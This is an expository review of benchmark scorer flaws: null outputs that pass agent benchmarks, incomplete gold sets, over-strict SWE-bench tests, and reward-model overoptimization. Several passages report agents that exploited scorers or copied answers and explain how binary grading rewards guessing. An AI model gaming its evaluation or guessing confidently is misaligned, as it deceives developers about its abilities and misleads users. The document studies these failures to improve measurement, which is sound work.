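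Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, but so does doing nothing, so the scorer passes both. Only 6% of τ-bench's retail tasks are impossible requests.

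Zhu and colleagues also considered an agent that does the opposite and prints the entire database. It passes a further 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, where the scorer only checks that the reply contains the right text. Munchkin also succeeded by including everything, because the scorer ignored the excess.

A scorer can reject every null output and still be faulty, so near misses are worth testing too. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) tested the scorers of several agent benchmarks with both. For τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the null output was an empty run, and the near miss was an agent's run with its last database change removed.

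In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to repair real software, and the benchmark runs tests on the result. The two outputs that should fail here were an empty repair and the correct repair with one line missing. Zhang, Bai and colleagues also cite an earlier audit in which 26 of the benchmark's 500 tasks had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

Some scorers grade a report of the work instead of the work. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The benchmark has an agent download trade records from an unreliable service, clean them and submit them with a description and a log. An empty data file with a tidy description and log scored 0.648 out of 1. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct ones. When the correct records came with a description that contradicted them, the score fell by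 0.398.

This partly explains a suspicious result on the benchmark's leaderboard, where two leading models had each scored 97.5 out of 100 and a simple script with no language model had scored 96.8. The other reason is that the software around the models did the difficult steps for them, such as retrying failed downloads and removing duplicates.

### Choosing the null outputs and fixing the scorer

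The right null output depends on what the scorer examines. The table suggests where to begin.

| Scorer | Outputs that should fail | Cause for alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Counts shared words | The whole input cut at arbitrary points; the input split at each verb; a gold answer with its key word replaced | A null or crude baseline beats a real system on any reported figure |
| Judge with a reference answer | An empty answer; a blank space; punctuation; an opening phrase with no content | The judge accepts any one of them more than a few per cent of the time |
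| Judge comparing two answers | The same answer twice; one fixed answer to every question | It picks a winner between identical answers more than 5% of the time, or the fixed answer wins more than about 1% |
| Checks the final state of a task | No action; all available data; a correct run without its last step | Any task passes |
| Runs tests on a program | The unchanged program; a correct repair with one line missing | Any task passes |
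| Grades a report or log | An empty file in the right format; invented data | Invented data scores about as well as correct data |

These limits are rules of thumb. Usami and colleagues chose the 5% limit for identical answers as a working threshold for their study. Their judges made no errors on 102 pairs of identical answers, which puts the true error rate below 2.9% with 95% confidence. By the same calculation, about 60 trials without an error would put it below 5%. Results for each null output and each question set should go in separate rows, because an average can hide the fact that a blank space succeeds more than half the time.

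Correct outputs have to go through the scorer as well, because a scorer that rejects everything would pass every null test. *Anchor* (2026), a method for building agent tasks in business software, reports both checks. On all 300 tasks, doing nothing scored zero and the reference solution earned full marks. For judges, the equivalent check uses pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Usami and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B with a neutral set of instructions and a stricter one. It never preferred one of two identical answers under either set, but it chose the better of two different answers 82.4% of the time under the neutral set and only 58.8% under the stricter one.

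If a null output earns points, the next step is to find the rule that awarded them. Some rules are simple to repair, such as one in CVE-Bench, a benchmark Zhu and colleagues worked on that tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. It counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the database had not executed it, which inflated the success rate by 32.5 percentage points. Impossible requests like those in τ-bench are harder to repair, because deleting them would also remove the test of whether an agent knows when to refuse. The benchmark could instead require the agent to tell the customer why the request is impossible, or report results on these requests separately.

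The retest should use null outputs that played no part in the repair. Zhao and colleagues did this when they trained Master-RM-7B, the last judge in the table above. They added 20,000 worthless answers, each only the first sentence of a longer solution, to its 160,000 training examples, and kept the ten test responses out of the training data. The judge's agreement with humans stayed high, so it had not simply learned to reject everything. Multi-sub RM is the fair comparison because it started from the same model and had the same training data without the additions. The extra examples reduced wrong acceptances from 1.1% to 0.1% on average, and from 11.5% to 2.9% in the worst case.

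Plausible fixes can fail or make the problem worse. Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason before answering and took a majority vote over five attempts. On a set of school arithmetic problems, this raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B wrongly accepted responses from 12.8% to 87.6%. Showing Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the correct answer, without the question, cut its wrong acceptance rate on the same problems from 87.6% to zero. On more open questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

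The last step is to rescore the real systems. On ComtradeBench, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues replaced the scorer with one that compared the submitted records with the true ones. Every model still tied, which could have suggested that they were equally good. When the models also had to do the difficult steps themselves, their scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models.

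### Whether real systems benefited

A null test shows that a system can gain undeserved points, but not that any system on the leaderboard did. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a research team's agent scored 100% on six of eight agent benchmarks without solving a task. The team built that agent to exploit the scorers, so its scores don't show how other agents got theirs.

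Subtracting the null score from other agents' scores is also wrong, because the total doesn't show which tasks an agent passed. In τ-bench's airline set, 38% of tasks need no action. An agent that passes 35% of all tasks may have passed only those that need no action and completed none of the others. Or it may have failed every no-action task by making changes it should have refused, and completed 56% of the others (35 of every 62). Anyone with the task-by-task results can find out by scoring the two groups separately.

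For OpenIE, the evidence that real systems benefited is stronger but indirect. The three neural extractors had recall of 0.60 to 0.67 on CaRB but only 0.09 to 0.21 on BenchIE, and they produce long triples of the kind that the naive baseline exploits. Both findings would be expected if much of their CaRB recall were undeserved. But BenchIE's exact matching also rejects any acceptable wording that its annotators missed, so the gap between the two figures does not measure undeserved credit.

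With agents, researchers can read the record of each run. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses a language model to sort passing runs into legitimate passes, unearned passes and reward hacking. To count as reward hacking, a run must show that the agent bypassed the evaluation in a way that affected, or was meant to affect, the grade. It must also show that the agent did so knowingly, unless the act is deceptive in itself. If an agent passed an impossible task because it gave up early, the pass would be unearned but would not count as reward hacking.

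*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) applies a similar detector to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks, to separate weaknesses that agents could have exploited from those they did exploit. In 38 of 53 hand-labelled runs, the agent had copied its answer from a source. The detector caught 29 of these, so a count of detected cases is likely to be too low.

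## Checking whether the gold set omits correct answers

When a scorer counts a correct answer as wrong, the reason is often that the gold set omits it. Annotators rarely think of every correct answer, or of every way to word the ones they do think of, so most gold sets for open-ended tasks are incomplete.

Missing answers lower every system's measured precision, but they distort comparisons only when the gold set omits a larger share of one system's correct outputs than of another's. Suppose two extractors are both right 80% of the time. If the gold set lacks 10% of one extractor's correct triples and 40% of the other's, their measured precision is 72% and 48%. The extractor whose style is further from the annotators' usually loses more precision.

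An incomplete gold set distorts recall differently, because recall covers only the listed facts. Finding or missing an unlisted fact doesn't change an extractor's recall.

### One sentence with two missing facts

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues give an example from CaRB involving CompactIE, the extractor they built to write short triples. The sentence begins "Applications use this service to record activity for a system" and adds that other OSIDs (a kind of software interface) "use the service to record data during development, debugging, or analysis". CaRB's scorer gave IMoJIE's two triples an F1 of 62.0 and CompactIE's five triples 39.7. The table's last column has a fresh judgement of each triple against the sentence.

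| From | Subject | Relation | Object | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold set | Applications | use this service to record | activity for a system | Yes |
| Gold set | other OSIDs | use the service to record | data | Yes |
| Gold set | other OSIDs | use the service to record data | during analysis | Yes |
| IMoJIE | Applications | use this service to record | activity for a system | Yes |
| IMoJIE | other OSIDs | use | the service to record data during … analysis | Yes |
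| CompactIE | Applications | use | this service to record activity for a system | Yes |
| CompactIE | other OSIDs | use | service to record data during development | Yes |
| CompactIE | other OSIDs | use | the service | Yes, but vague |
| CompactIE | the service | record | data during debugging | Debatable |
| CompactIE | the service | record | data during analysis | Debatable |

In the debatable triples, the service records the data, but in the sentence the OSIDs record it using the service. A strict judge would reject both triples, and a lenient one would accept them.

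The gold set has a triple about analysis but omits development and debugging. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues removed some longer gold triples before scoring, but that doesn't explain the omission, because a triple about development would have the same form as the one about analysis.

They describe CompactIE's output as more exhaustive than both the gold set and IMoJIE's output. It does cover more than the gold set, but it is doubtful that it covers more than IMoJIE's output. The ellipsis in IMoJIE's second triple probably stands for "development, debugging, or", in which case IMoJIE found all three activities and put them in one long object. CompactIE's output has more triples but may not contain more information.

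Scoring the printed triples by hand with CaRB's rules reproduces CompactIE's 39.7 exactly. The same calculation gives IMoJIE between 67 and 71, depending on the text omitted at the ellipsis, so the table may not show the exact output that scored 62.0.

Adding the two missing facts to the gold set, in the same form as the triple about analysis, raises CompactIE's score to 51.3 and lowers IMoJIE's to about 64. The gap shrinks from at least 27 points to 12 or 13, so the missing facts account for more than half of the original gap.

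Much of the rest comes from where the relation ends. CompactIE's first triple has the same ten words in the same order as the first gold triple. The annotator ended the relation after "record" and CompactIE ended it after "use", so the scorer credits only six of the ten words. Neither choice is wrong, but one of them is the annotator's. (CompactIE's developers picked this sentence to make their case, so it can't show how common the problem is.)

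### How annotation rules create a house style

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained CaRB's crowd workers on four rules:

- Completeness: try to extract everything the sentence asserts.
- Assertedness: write only what the sentence implies.
- Informativeness: put as much relevant information as possible into each argument.
- Atomicity: make each triple indivisible, and split conjunctions whenever possible.

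Omitting the triples about development and debugging breaks the completeness and atomicity rules. More often, the rules conflict, because a long argument is informative but may contain a fact that could stand alone. For a sentence about image-editing software, CaRB's gold set has the short triple (high bit depths; can be required for; film work). It also has a triple whose subject, "its support for high bit depths which can be required for film work", repeats that fact. An extractor that keeps its subjects short loses recall on the longer triple, even if its other triples state everything in it.

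Bhardwaj and colleagues also moved prepositions from the start of the object to the end of the relation. Their printed examples don't always follow this convention. One has "is named" as the relation and "in his honour" as the object. An extractor can therefore lose credit for a word whether or not it follows the convention.

WiRe57 follows different annotation conventions. Léchelle and colleagues aimed for minimal triples and an exhaustive list. From "Solo Piano is a great album of classical piano compositions" they take three facts: that it is great, that it is an album, and that it is an album of classical piano compositions. CompactIE trails IMoJIE on CaRB, 45.0 to 46.5, but leads on WiRe57, 31.8 to 27.0. The two benchmarks also use different scorers, so the gold sets may not account for the whole reversal.

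The way a gold set is made can exclude whole kinds of fact. OIE2016's gold triples came from questions about verbs. Léchelle and colleagues found that, for a sentence mentioning "Paul Johanson, Monsanto's director of plant sciences", the set has no triple giving his job, because no verb links him to it. An extractor that gets facts from such phrases is marked down for them.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how much CaRB leaves out. Two of them annotated 50 sentences, merged their lists, and scored CaRB's gold triples against the merged list as if those triples were a system's output. CaRB's triples had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.71, compared with 0.65 and 0.55 for OIE2016's. If the experts' triples were scored against CaRB's instead, their F1 would presumably be closer to 0.8 than to 1. A near-perfect extractor could score roughly the same, though one that copied the crowd workers'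 habits could score higher.

### Search results that nobody judged

Search researchers have dealt with incomplete gold sets for decades. Their gold sets list the documents relevant to each query. People judged every document in the earliest test collections, which is practical only for small collections. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) recounts how the evaluation series TREC introduced pooling to build much larger ones. Assessors judge only the documents that at least one participating system ranks near the top, and scorers usually count the rest as irrelevant.

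This is fair to the systems in the pool, but a later system that finds relevant documents by a new method gets no credit for them. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) warns that such collections may encourage researchers to search only "under the lamplight", among documents that older techniques can already find. It recommends reporting what share of a system's results nobody has judged, but adds that a high share isn't bad in itself, as long as the judged documents are a fair sample of the relevant ones.

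*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured the effect by leaving out one family of search models at a time and treating the documents that only that family had found as irrelevant. Ten pairs of systems changed order on a collection of Covid-19 research, eight on a collection of financial questions, and one on a third collection. None changed on a fourth, where the families found much the same documents. Judging the missing documents restored the order of all 19 pairs, as expected, because removing those judgments had caused the errors.

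A gold set can also be incomplete without being the cause of a surprising result. On Touché 2020, a collection of arguments on controversial questions, the old keyword method BM25 beat newer neural systems, and missing judgments were an obvious possible cause. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (2024) reports that BM25 still led by at least 6.7 points after researchers cleaned the collection and judged every unjudged document in the systems' top ten.

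Language models can fill in missing relevance judgments cheaply. In *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024) kept only 10% of the judgments in three collections and had a model supply the rest. With GPT-3.5, the results correlated at 0.92 with those from the original judgments. But they deleted relevant documents at random, whereas real omissions are mostly documents that earlier systems couldn't find, so the test may be easier than the real problem.

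### Correct answers missing from question-answering keys

In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) rechecked the answers that 12 systems gave to 301 questions from NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark. The usual scorer accepts an answer only if it matches a gold answer exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. Two of the researchers judged all 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system had given them or which were gold answers. A third person settled the 202 disagreements. The team then added the accepted answers to the gold set and rescored every system.

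The table shows four of the systems. The counts in the last column follow from the published percentages.

| System | Exact match | After judging | Correct answers among those marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | 177 of 263 (67%) |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 126 of 199 (63%) |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 60 of 141 (43%) |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 39 of 163 (24%) |

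DPR copies short answers out of Wikipedia passages, which is close to how annotators produced the gold answers. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, writes in its own words, and exact match missed far more of its correct answers. EMDR² had the highest exact-match score of the 12 systems. After judging, InstructGPT with examples ranked first, but its lead of eight questions is too small to be sure of. The version without examples rose from far below DPR to well above it, a change too large for any plausible judging error to undo.

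The two InstructGPT rows compare the same model with and without 64 sample questions and their gold answers. Seeing the samples raised its exact-match score by 21 points, but its accuracy according to the judges rose by only four. Most of the apparent gain came from learning how the annotators phrase their answers.

The judges accepted 493 answers that the scorer had rejected. About half meant the same as a gold answer, a fifth answered questions with several possible answers, and 15% were more or less specific than the gold answer, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". A tenth were not omissions from the gold set, because they contained the gold answer inside a longer sentence and a more tolerant matching rule would have accepted them.

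*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found that exact matching often rejects answers that people accept but seldom accepts ones they reject, so a check can concentrate on the rejected answers. That wouldn't be safe with CaRB, which gives partial credit to wrong triples.

### Tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified uses tests instead of a gold set. The tests come from the change that originally fixed each bug, and they may require details of that change that are missing from the bug report. When they do, a working fix that differs in those details fails the tests.

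In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. These were the tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

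- In 35.5%, the tests demanded one particular implementation. In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report. Any repair that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't request. The original change behind a task from the mathematics library sympy fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.
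- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI's summary describes 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks as having tests that reject correct solutions, but the breakdown supports that description for only 54.3%. Neither figure is a rate for the whole benchmark, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model tended to fail. The 59.4% corresponds to 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362.

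Overly strict tests also reward contamination, because a model that has memorized the original change can supply details missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and correctly identified it as part of a later version of the software.

The omissions can also affect other research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had software maintainers review repairs that passed the benchmark's tests. It assumed that maintainers would reject every repair that failed the tests. It called this assumption fairly reasonable because people had screened the benchmark, although OpenAI had published its audit two weeks earlier.

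OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it had the same problem. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and some because their tests are too weak, and withdraws the recommendation.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) tested whether strict tests affect the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Two language models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks as having tests that go beyond the description. After another model call loosened the tests for most of these tasks, they reran 2,186 failed repairs from the top 30 systems on the loosened tests, and 61% passed. If all the repairs that passed count as correct, each system gains between 33 and 60 tasks and 28 of the 30 change rank. A system in third place with 394 solved tasks moves to first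 with 439, and one that shared first place with 396 drops to third with 437.

These gains are upper limits, because looser tests also accept more wrong repairs. When Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the repairs that had failed then passed. The new order at the top is also uncertain, because first and second place differ by only one task, as do second and third. It is safer to conclude only that the published order among the leaders was unreliable.

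Making tests stricter to catch wrong repairs can also make them reject correct ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a project that added tests to SWE-bench Verified to catch wrong repairs. When the project's developers inspected the new tests, they found that some were tied to the original repair in 53 of the 500 tasks, and they revised or removed those tests.

### Estimating the damage for each system

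Checking every rejected output is rarely practical, but a sample is enough to estimate how much each system has lost.

1. Score all the systems and collect the outputs marked wrong. If the scorer gives partial credit, decide beforehand how low a score counts as wrong.
2. Draw the same number of these at random for each system. A sample of the hardest cases, like OpenAI's, is good for finding faults but can't give an overall rate.
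3. Mix in some outputs that the scorer accepted, hide the systems' names, and have people judge each output against the source text, not against the gold set.
4. For each system, divide the number of accepted outputs by the number sampled from those marked wrong. This is its false-error rate.
5. Multiply that rate by the total number marked wrong, add the result to the number marked correct, and rank the systems again.

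A language model is a risky substitute for the people in step 3. When Kamalloo and colleagues used InstructGPT as the judge, it accepted 30 of 47 long answers containing claims that the human judges could not support, and ranked the wrong version of InstructGPT first.

In an invented example, extractor L writes long triples, as the annotators did, and extractor S writes short ones. Each outputs 1,000 triples, and judges check 100 of each extractor's rejected triples.

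| | Extractor L | Extractor S |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correct | 620 | 560 |
| Marked wrong | 380 | 440 |
| Accepted by judges | 15 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Estimated correct among those marked wrong | 57 | 220 |
| Precision before correction | 62.0% | 56.0% |
| Precision after correction | 67.7% | 78.0% |

Extractor L led by 6 points and now trails by 10.3. With samples of this size, the 95% margin of error on the 10.3-point gap is about 5 points, so the new order is fairly reliable. If the judges had checked only 20 triples from each extractor and accepted them at the same rates, the margin would be about 11 points and the order would be uncertain.

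Search researchers sometimes skip the judging and report a range of scores instead. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) describes measures that calculate one score with all unjudged documents counted as irrelevant and another with all of them counted as relevant. This works when few outputs lack a judgement. In the invented example, the ranges would be 62–100% and 56–100%, which overlap too much to establish the order.

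The calculation assumes that every output marked correct really is correct. Judges test this assumption when they review the accepted outputs mixed into the sample. If they reject some of them, the same arithmetic gives the number to subtract.

To correct recall, evaluators must also judge whether each accepted output rewords a fact in the gold set or states a new one. If it rewords a fact, the system gets credit for finding that fact, unless it had already found it. If it states a new fact, evaluators add that fact to the gold set for every system, including those that missed it.

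If the order of the systems changes, the accepted answers should go into the gold set before anyone rescores the systems. These answers need to come from all the systems, as in Kamalloo and colleagues' study, because adding answers from only one would bias the gold set towards that system's style. A later system with a new style will need its own sample, for the same reason that a search engine outside the original pool does.

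## Tracing how a system comes to fit its scorer

Judging a system's rejected outputs shows how much its style lowered its score, but not where the style came from. The remedy depends on the origin. If an extractor writes long triples because it learned from long triples, its developers can change the training data. If it writes them because its developers kept whichever version scored best, they need to choose versions using a different score.

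### Four ways for a score to shape a system

The mildest way a system comes to fit its scorer is through selection. Developers try many settings and save many versions of a model during training (checkpoints), then keep the one that scores best on validation sentences, which are separate from the test sentences. Part of that version's lead is luck. If 20 versions are equally good and random error moves each score by about half a point, the best of them will score about 0.9 points above the average. The lead from luck disappears on the test sentences, but any fit to the scorer's quirks remains because the same scorer is used there. A good test score is therefore no evidence against such a fit.

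A model can also learn from examples that resemble the gold set, with triples of the same length, prepositions in the same slot and the same treatment of "and". Nobody has to run the scorer for this to happen, and the developers may not know about the resemblance.

With reranking, a system generates several candidates and returns the one a metric rates highest. A benchmark's own scorer needs gold answers, which a working system doesn't have, so developers use a substitute. In translation, this is often a learned metric that estimates quality. That metric is then no longer an independent check on the result, because the system picked each output for its high score, and part of that score may be undeserved. A second metric trained on the same human ratings may share these errors.

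Reinforcement learning does the most to fit a system to its scorer. Developers use the score as a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Unlike reranking, which can only choose among outputs the model already produces, reinforcement learning can lead the model to outputs it would almost never have produced before.

### Did neural extractors overfit to CaRB?

Gashteovski and colleagues attribute neural extractors' good CaRB scores to similar training data, while Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute them to tuning on the scoring function. Neither paper tests its explanation with an experiment, but other published results help assess these explanations.

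Kolluru and colleagues tried various learning rates, batch sizes and other settings for OpenIE6 and kept the model with the best CaRB F1 on validation sentences, but there is little sign that this fitted the model to CaRB's matching rule. They penalised the extractor during training for leaving out important words or handling verbs badly, which raised F1 by 1.6 points under CaRB's rule and by 1.7, 4.2 and 1.9 points under the one-to-one, OIE2016 and WiRe57 rules. Of four versions of the extractor with different sets of penalties, the same one scored highest under both CaRB's rule and WiRe57's. They also kept the conjunction analyser even though it lowered the CaRB score.

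All of these comparisons use CaRB's gold triples, so they can't show whether the extractor fits the gold set's style. *When to Use What* (Pei, Jindal and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence by retraining six neural extractors (three of them stages of OpenIE6) on each of four training sets and testing them on five gold sets. The table shows F1 under CaRB's scoring function for three of the gold sets, averaged over the extractors.

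| Training set | Source of its triples | OIE2016 gold | CaRB gold | WiRe57 gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OIE4 | An older extractor, OpenIE4 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 41.6 |
| SpanOIE | OpenIE4, with less filtering | 47.8 | 47.1 | 38.1 |
| IMoJIE | Three older extractors | 42.3 | 44.7 | 37.3 |
| LSOIE | Questions and answers about verbs | 56.4 | 41.2 | 25.7 |

Training on LSOIE gives the best result on OIE2016's gold triples and the worst on CaRB's, even though CaRB's sentences come from OIE2016 and the scoring function is the same for both. This is probably because LSOIE and OIE2016 both derive from questions and answers about verbs. Pei and colleagues note that similar rules generated both datasets.

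Changing the scoring function matters much less. Under WiRe57's rule, the four training sets rank in the same order as before on four of the five gold sets. On the fifth, two training sets that were less than a point apart swap places. The extractors therefore seem to have learned the style of a gold set, and the matching rule seems to have had little effect. But both rules count shared words, and Pei and colleagues left out BenchIE, so their experiment can't show how the retrained extractors would score under exact matching.

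OpenIE6 was trained on OpenIE4's output for 92,774 Wikipedia sentences. OpenIE4 is years older than CaRB, so nobody designed its triples to suit CaRB's scorer. OpenIE4 and CaRB may resemble each other because both reflect the same idea of a good triple. The researcher Mausam co-wrote the CaRB and OpenIE6 papers, as well as the paper that Kolluru and colleagues cite for OpenIE4.

Triple length explains another part of the pattern. RnnOIE appeared in 2018, a year before CaRB, so its developers can't have tuned it to CaRB. Its F1 is still 38 points higher on CaRB than on BenchIE, the same gap as for the later Multi2OIE. The naive baseline, which has no training, has a gap of 33 points, slightly more than OpenIE6's 31. A large gap between the two benchmarks therefore doesn't prove tuning, since any program that writes long triples can have one.

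Neural extractors probably inherit much of this length from their training data. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that the subjects, relations and objects in an existing training set averaged 7.9 words. Judging by its size, this is the set OpenIE6 was trained on. They made a new set by running IMoJIE on one clause at a time, which cut the average to 4.6 words, and trained CompactIE on it. On CaRB's sentences, CompactIE's subjects, relations and objects average 5.1 words, compared with 6.1 to 6.4 for the three other neural systems they tested.

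CompactIE scores 1.5 points below IMoJIE on CaRB but 7.6 points above it on BenchIE (26.2 against 18.6). The new training data can't account for all of this gain, because CompactIE also has a different design and splits conjunctions beforehand. OpenIE6, which also splits conjunctions but was trained on the longer examples, scores 25.3 on BenchIE.

Neural extractors fit CaRB, but the evidence for deliberate or accidental tuning to its scoring function is weak. Inherited training data and long triples explain most of what was attributed to tuning. If researchers abandon designs that score badly on CaRB, the published systems will also suit CaRB even if nobody adjusted any of them, and this selection would not be visible in any single paper.

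A direct test would require few resources. Someone could train one extractor, choose one checkpoint by CaRB F1 and another by a fact-level score, and ask people to judge the outputs without knowing which checkpoint produced them.

### Summarisers trained on ROUGE

Researchers have trained summarisation systems directly on ROUGE, a metric that scores a summary by the words and word sequences it shares with a reference summary. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) compares three summarisers: one trained in the usual way, to predict the words of reference summaries, one trained by reinforcement learning to raise ROUGE, and one trained on both goals. For 100 news articles, five people rated each summary without knowing which system had written it.

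The system trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but wrote the least readable summaries. The mixed system had the best ratings for both readability and relevance, and a higher ROUGE score than the conventionally trained one. Some optimisation of ROUGE was therefore useful, as long as another goal kept the text readable.

*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) offers the explanation that training on ROUGE alone may erase some of what a model learned about normal text by predicting the next word. ROUGE can't detect this loss when it is both the reward and the test. The paper's systems learned from a reward that combined several measures and gave ROUGE-L less weight, and human judges found their summaries significantly more relevant.

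Another way to limit the damage is to restrict what the reward can change. The system in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) uses reinforcement learning to choose sentences from the article, and a separate component rewrites them. In a test on 100 articles, with three judges for each, its summaries were preferred to those of an earlier system for both relevance and readability. A system can therefore use such a reward and still write well, but the two systems differed in other ways, so the test doesn't show that the reward improved the writing.

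### How true quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a system is optimised harder against its scorer. The scorers were reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Collecting enough human choices would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and treated the large model's score of the results as the truth.

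They used two methods. Best-of-n is a form of reranking in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The other was reinforcement learning. To express how far each method had moved the model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in true reward R followed these curves:

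- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly true quality improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that d. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its gain is gone at e (about 2.7) times that d.

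Suppose a poor metric has α = 1 and β = 0.5. The best-of-n gain then peaks at d = 1, which corresponds to choosing among about six candidates. With about 150 candidates, the chosen answers are no better than the model's ordinary answers. The metric's own score would keep rising over this whole range, as the proxies' scores did in the experiments.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it also successfully predicted the results when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training choices led to higher true scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 choices the proxies were hardly better than chance.

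The decline is harder to explain than the shortfall. If a proxy's score were the true reward plus independent random noise, both normally distributed, selecting high scores would partly select high noise. If the two had equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would add only half a point of true reward on average. But the true reward would still rise with the proxy score. In the experiments it fell, so simple noise can't be the whole cause. The proxies may also have had systematic faults that stronger optimisation exploited.

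*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 served as the judge of true quality. Correcting for the known bias of answer length during training did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

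Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows with the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model and M is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy. Once K reaches roughly log M, moving further from the starting model brings no benefit and risks a decline.

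They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge and between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. The best true gain grew very slowly. If it were proportional to the square root of log M, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M itself fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

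In all three studies, a model's scores served as the measure of true quality, and people might have judged some answers differently. The constants also don't apply to a fixed program such as CaRB's scorer, which wasn't trained on comparisons. The shape of the curve probably does apply, and the ROUGE experiment, which used human judges, also suggests this.

### Why right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing

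A scorer can grade every answer correctly and still encourage bad behaviour. Many question-answering benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. If it always guesses, it scores about 64 and makes about 36 false statements, whereas if it admits ignorance, it scores 60 and makes none. A developer who selects checkpoints by this score will prefer the version that guesses, and reinforcement learning on the same score will directly train the model to guess.

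If each wrong answer loses c points, a guess earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). Guessing is then worthwhile only above 50% confidence with a one-point deduction, and only above 75% with a three-point deduction. With a one-point deduction, the guessing model in the example scores 28 and the other still scores 60.

F1 penalises wrong outputs, but it can still reward a system for adding triples that are probably wrong. It equals twice the number of correct outputs divided by the total number of outputs and gold facts. Adding one more triple raises F1 on average if its chance of being a correct new fact is greater than half the current F1. An extractor with an F1 of 0.50 can therefore expect to raise its score by adding any triple with more than a one-in-four chance of being a correct new fact. Someone filling a database that nobody will check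 would want a much higher threshold.

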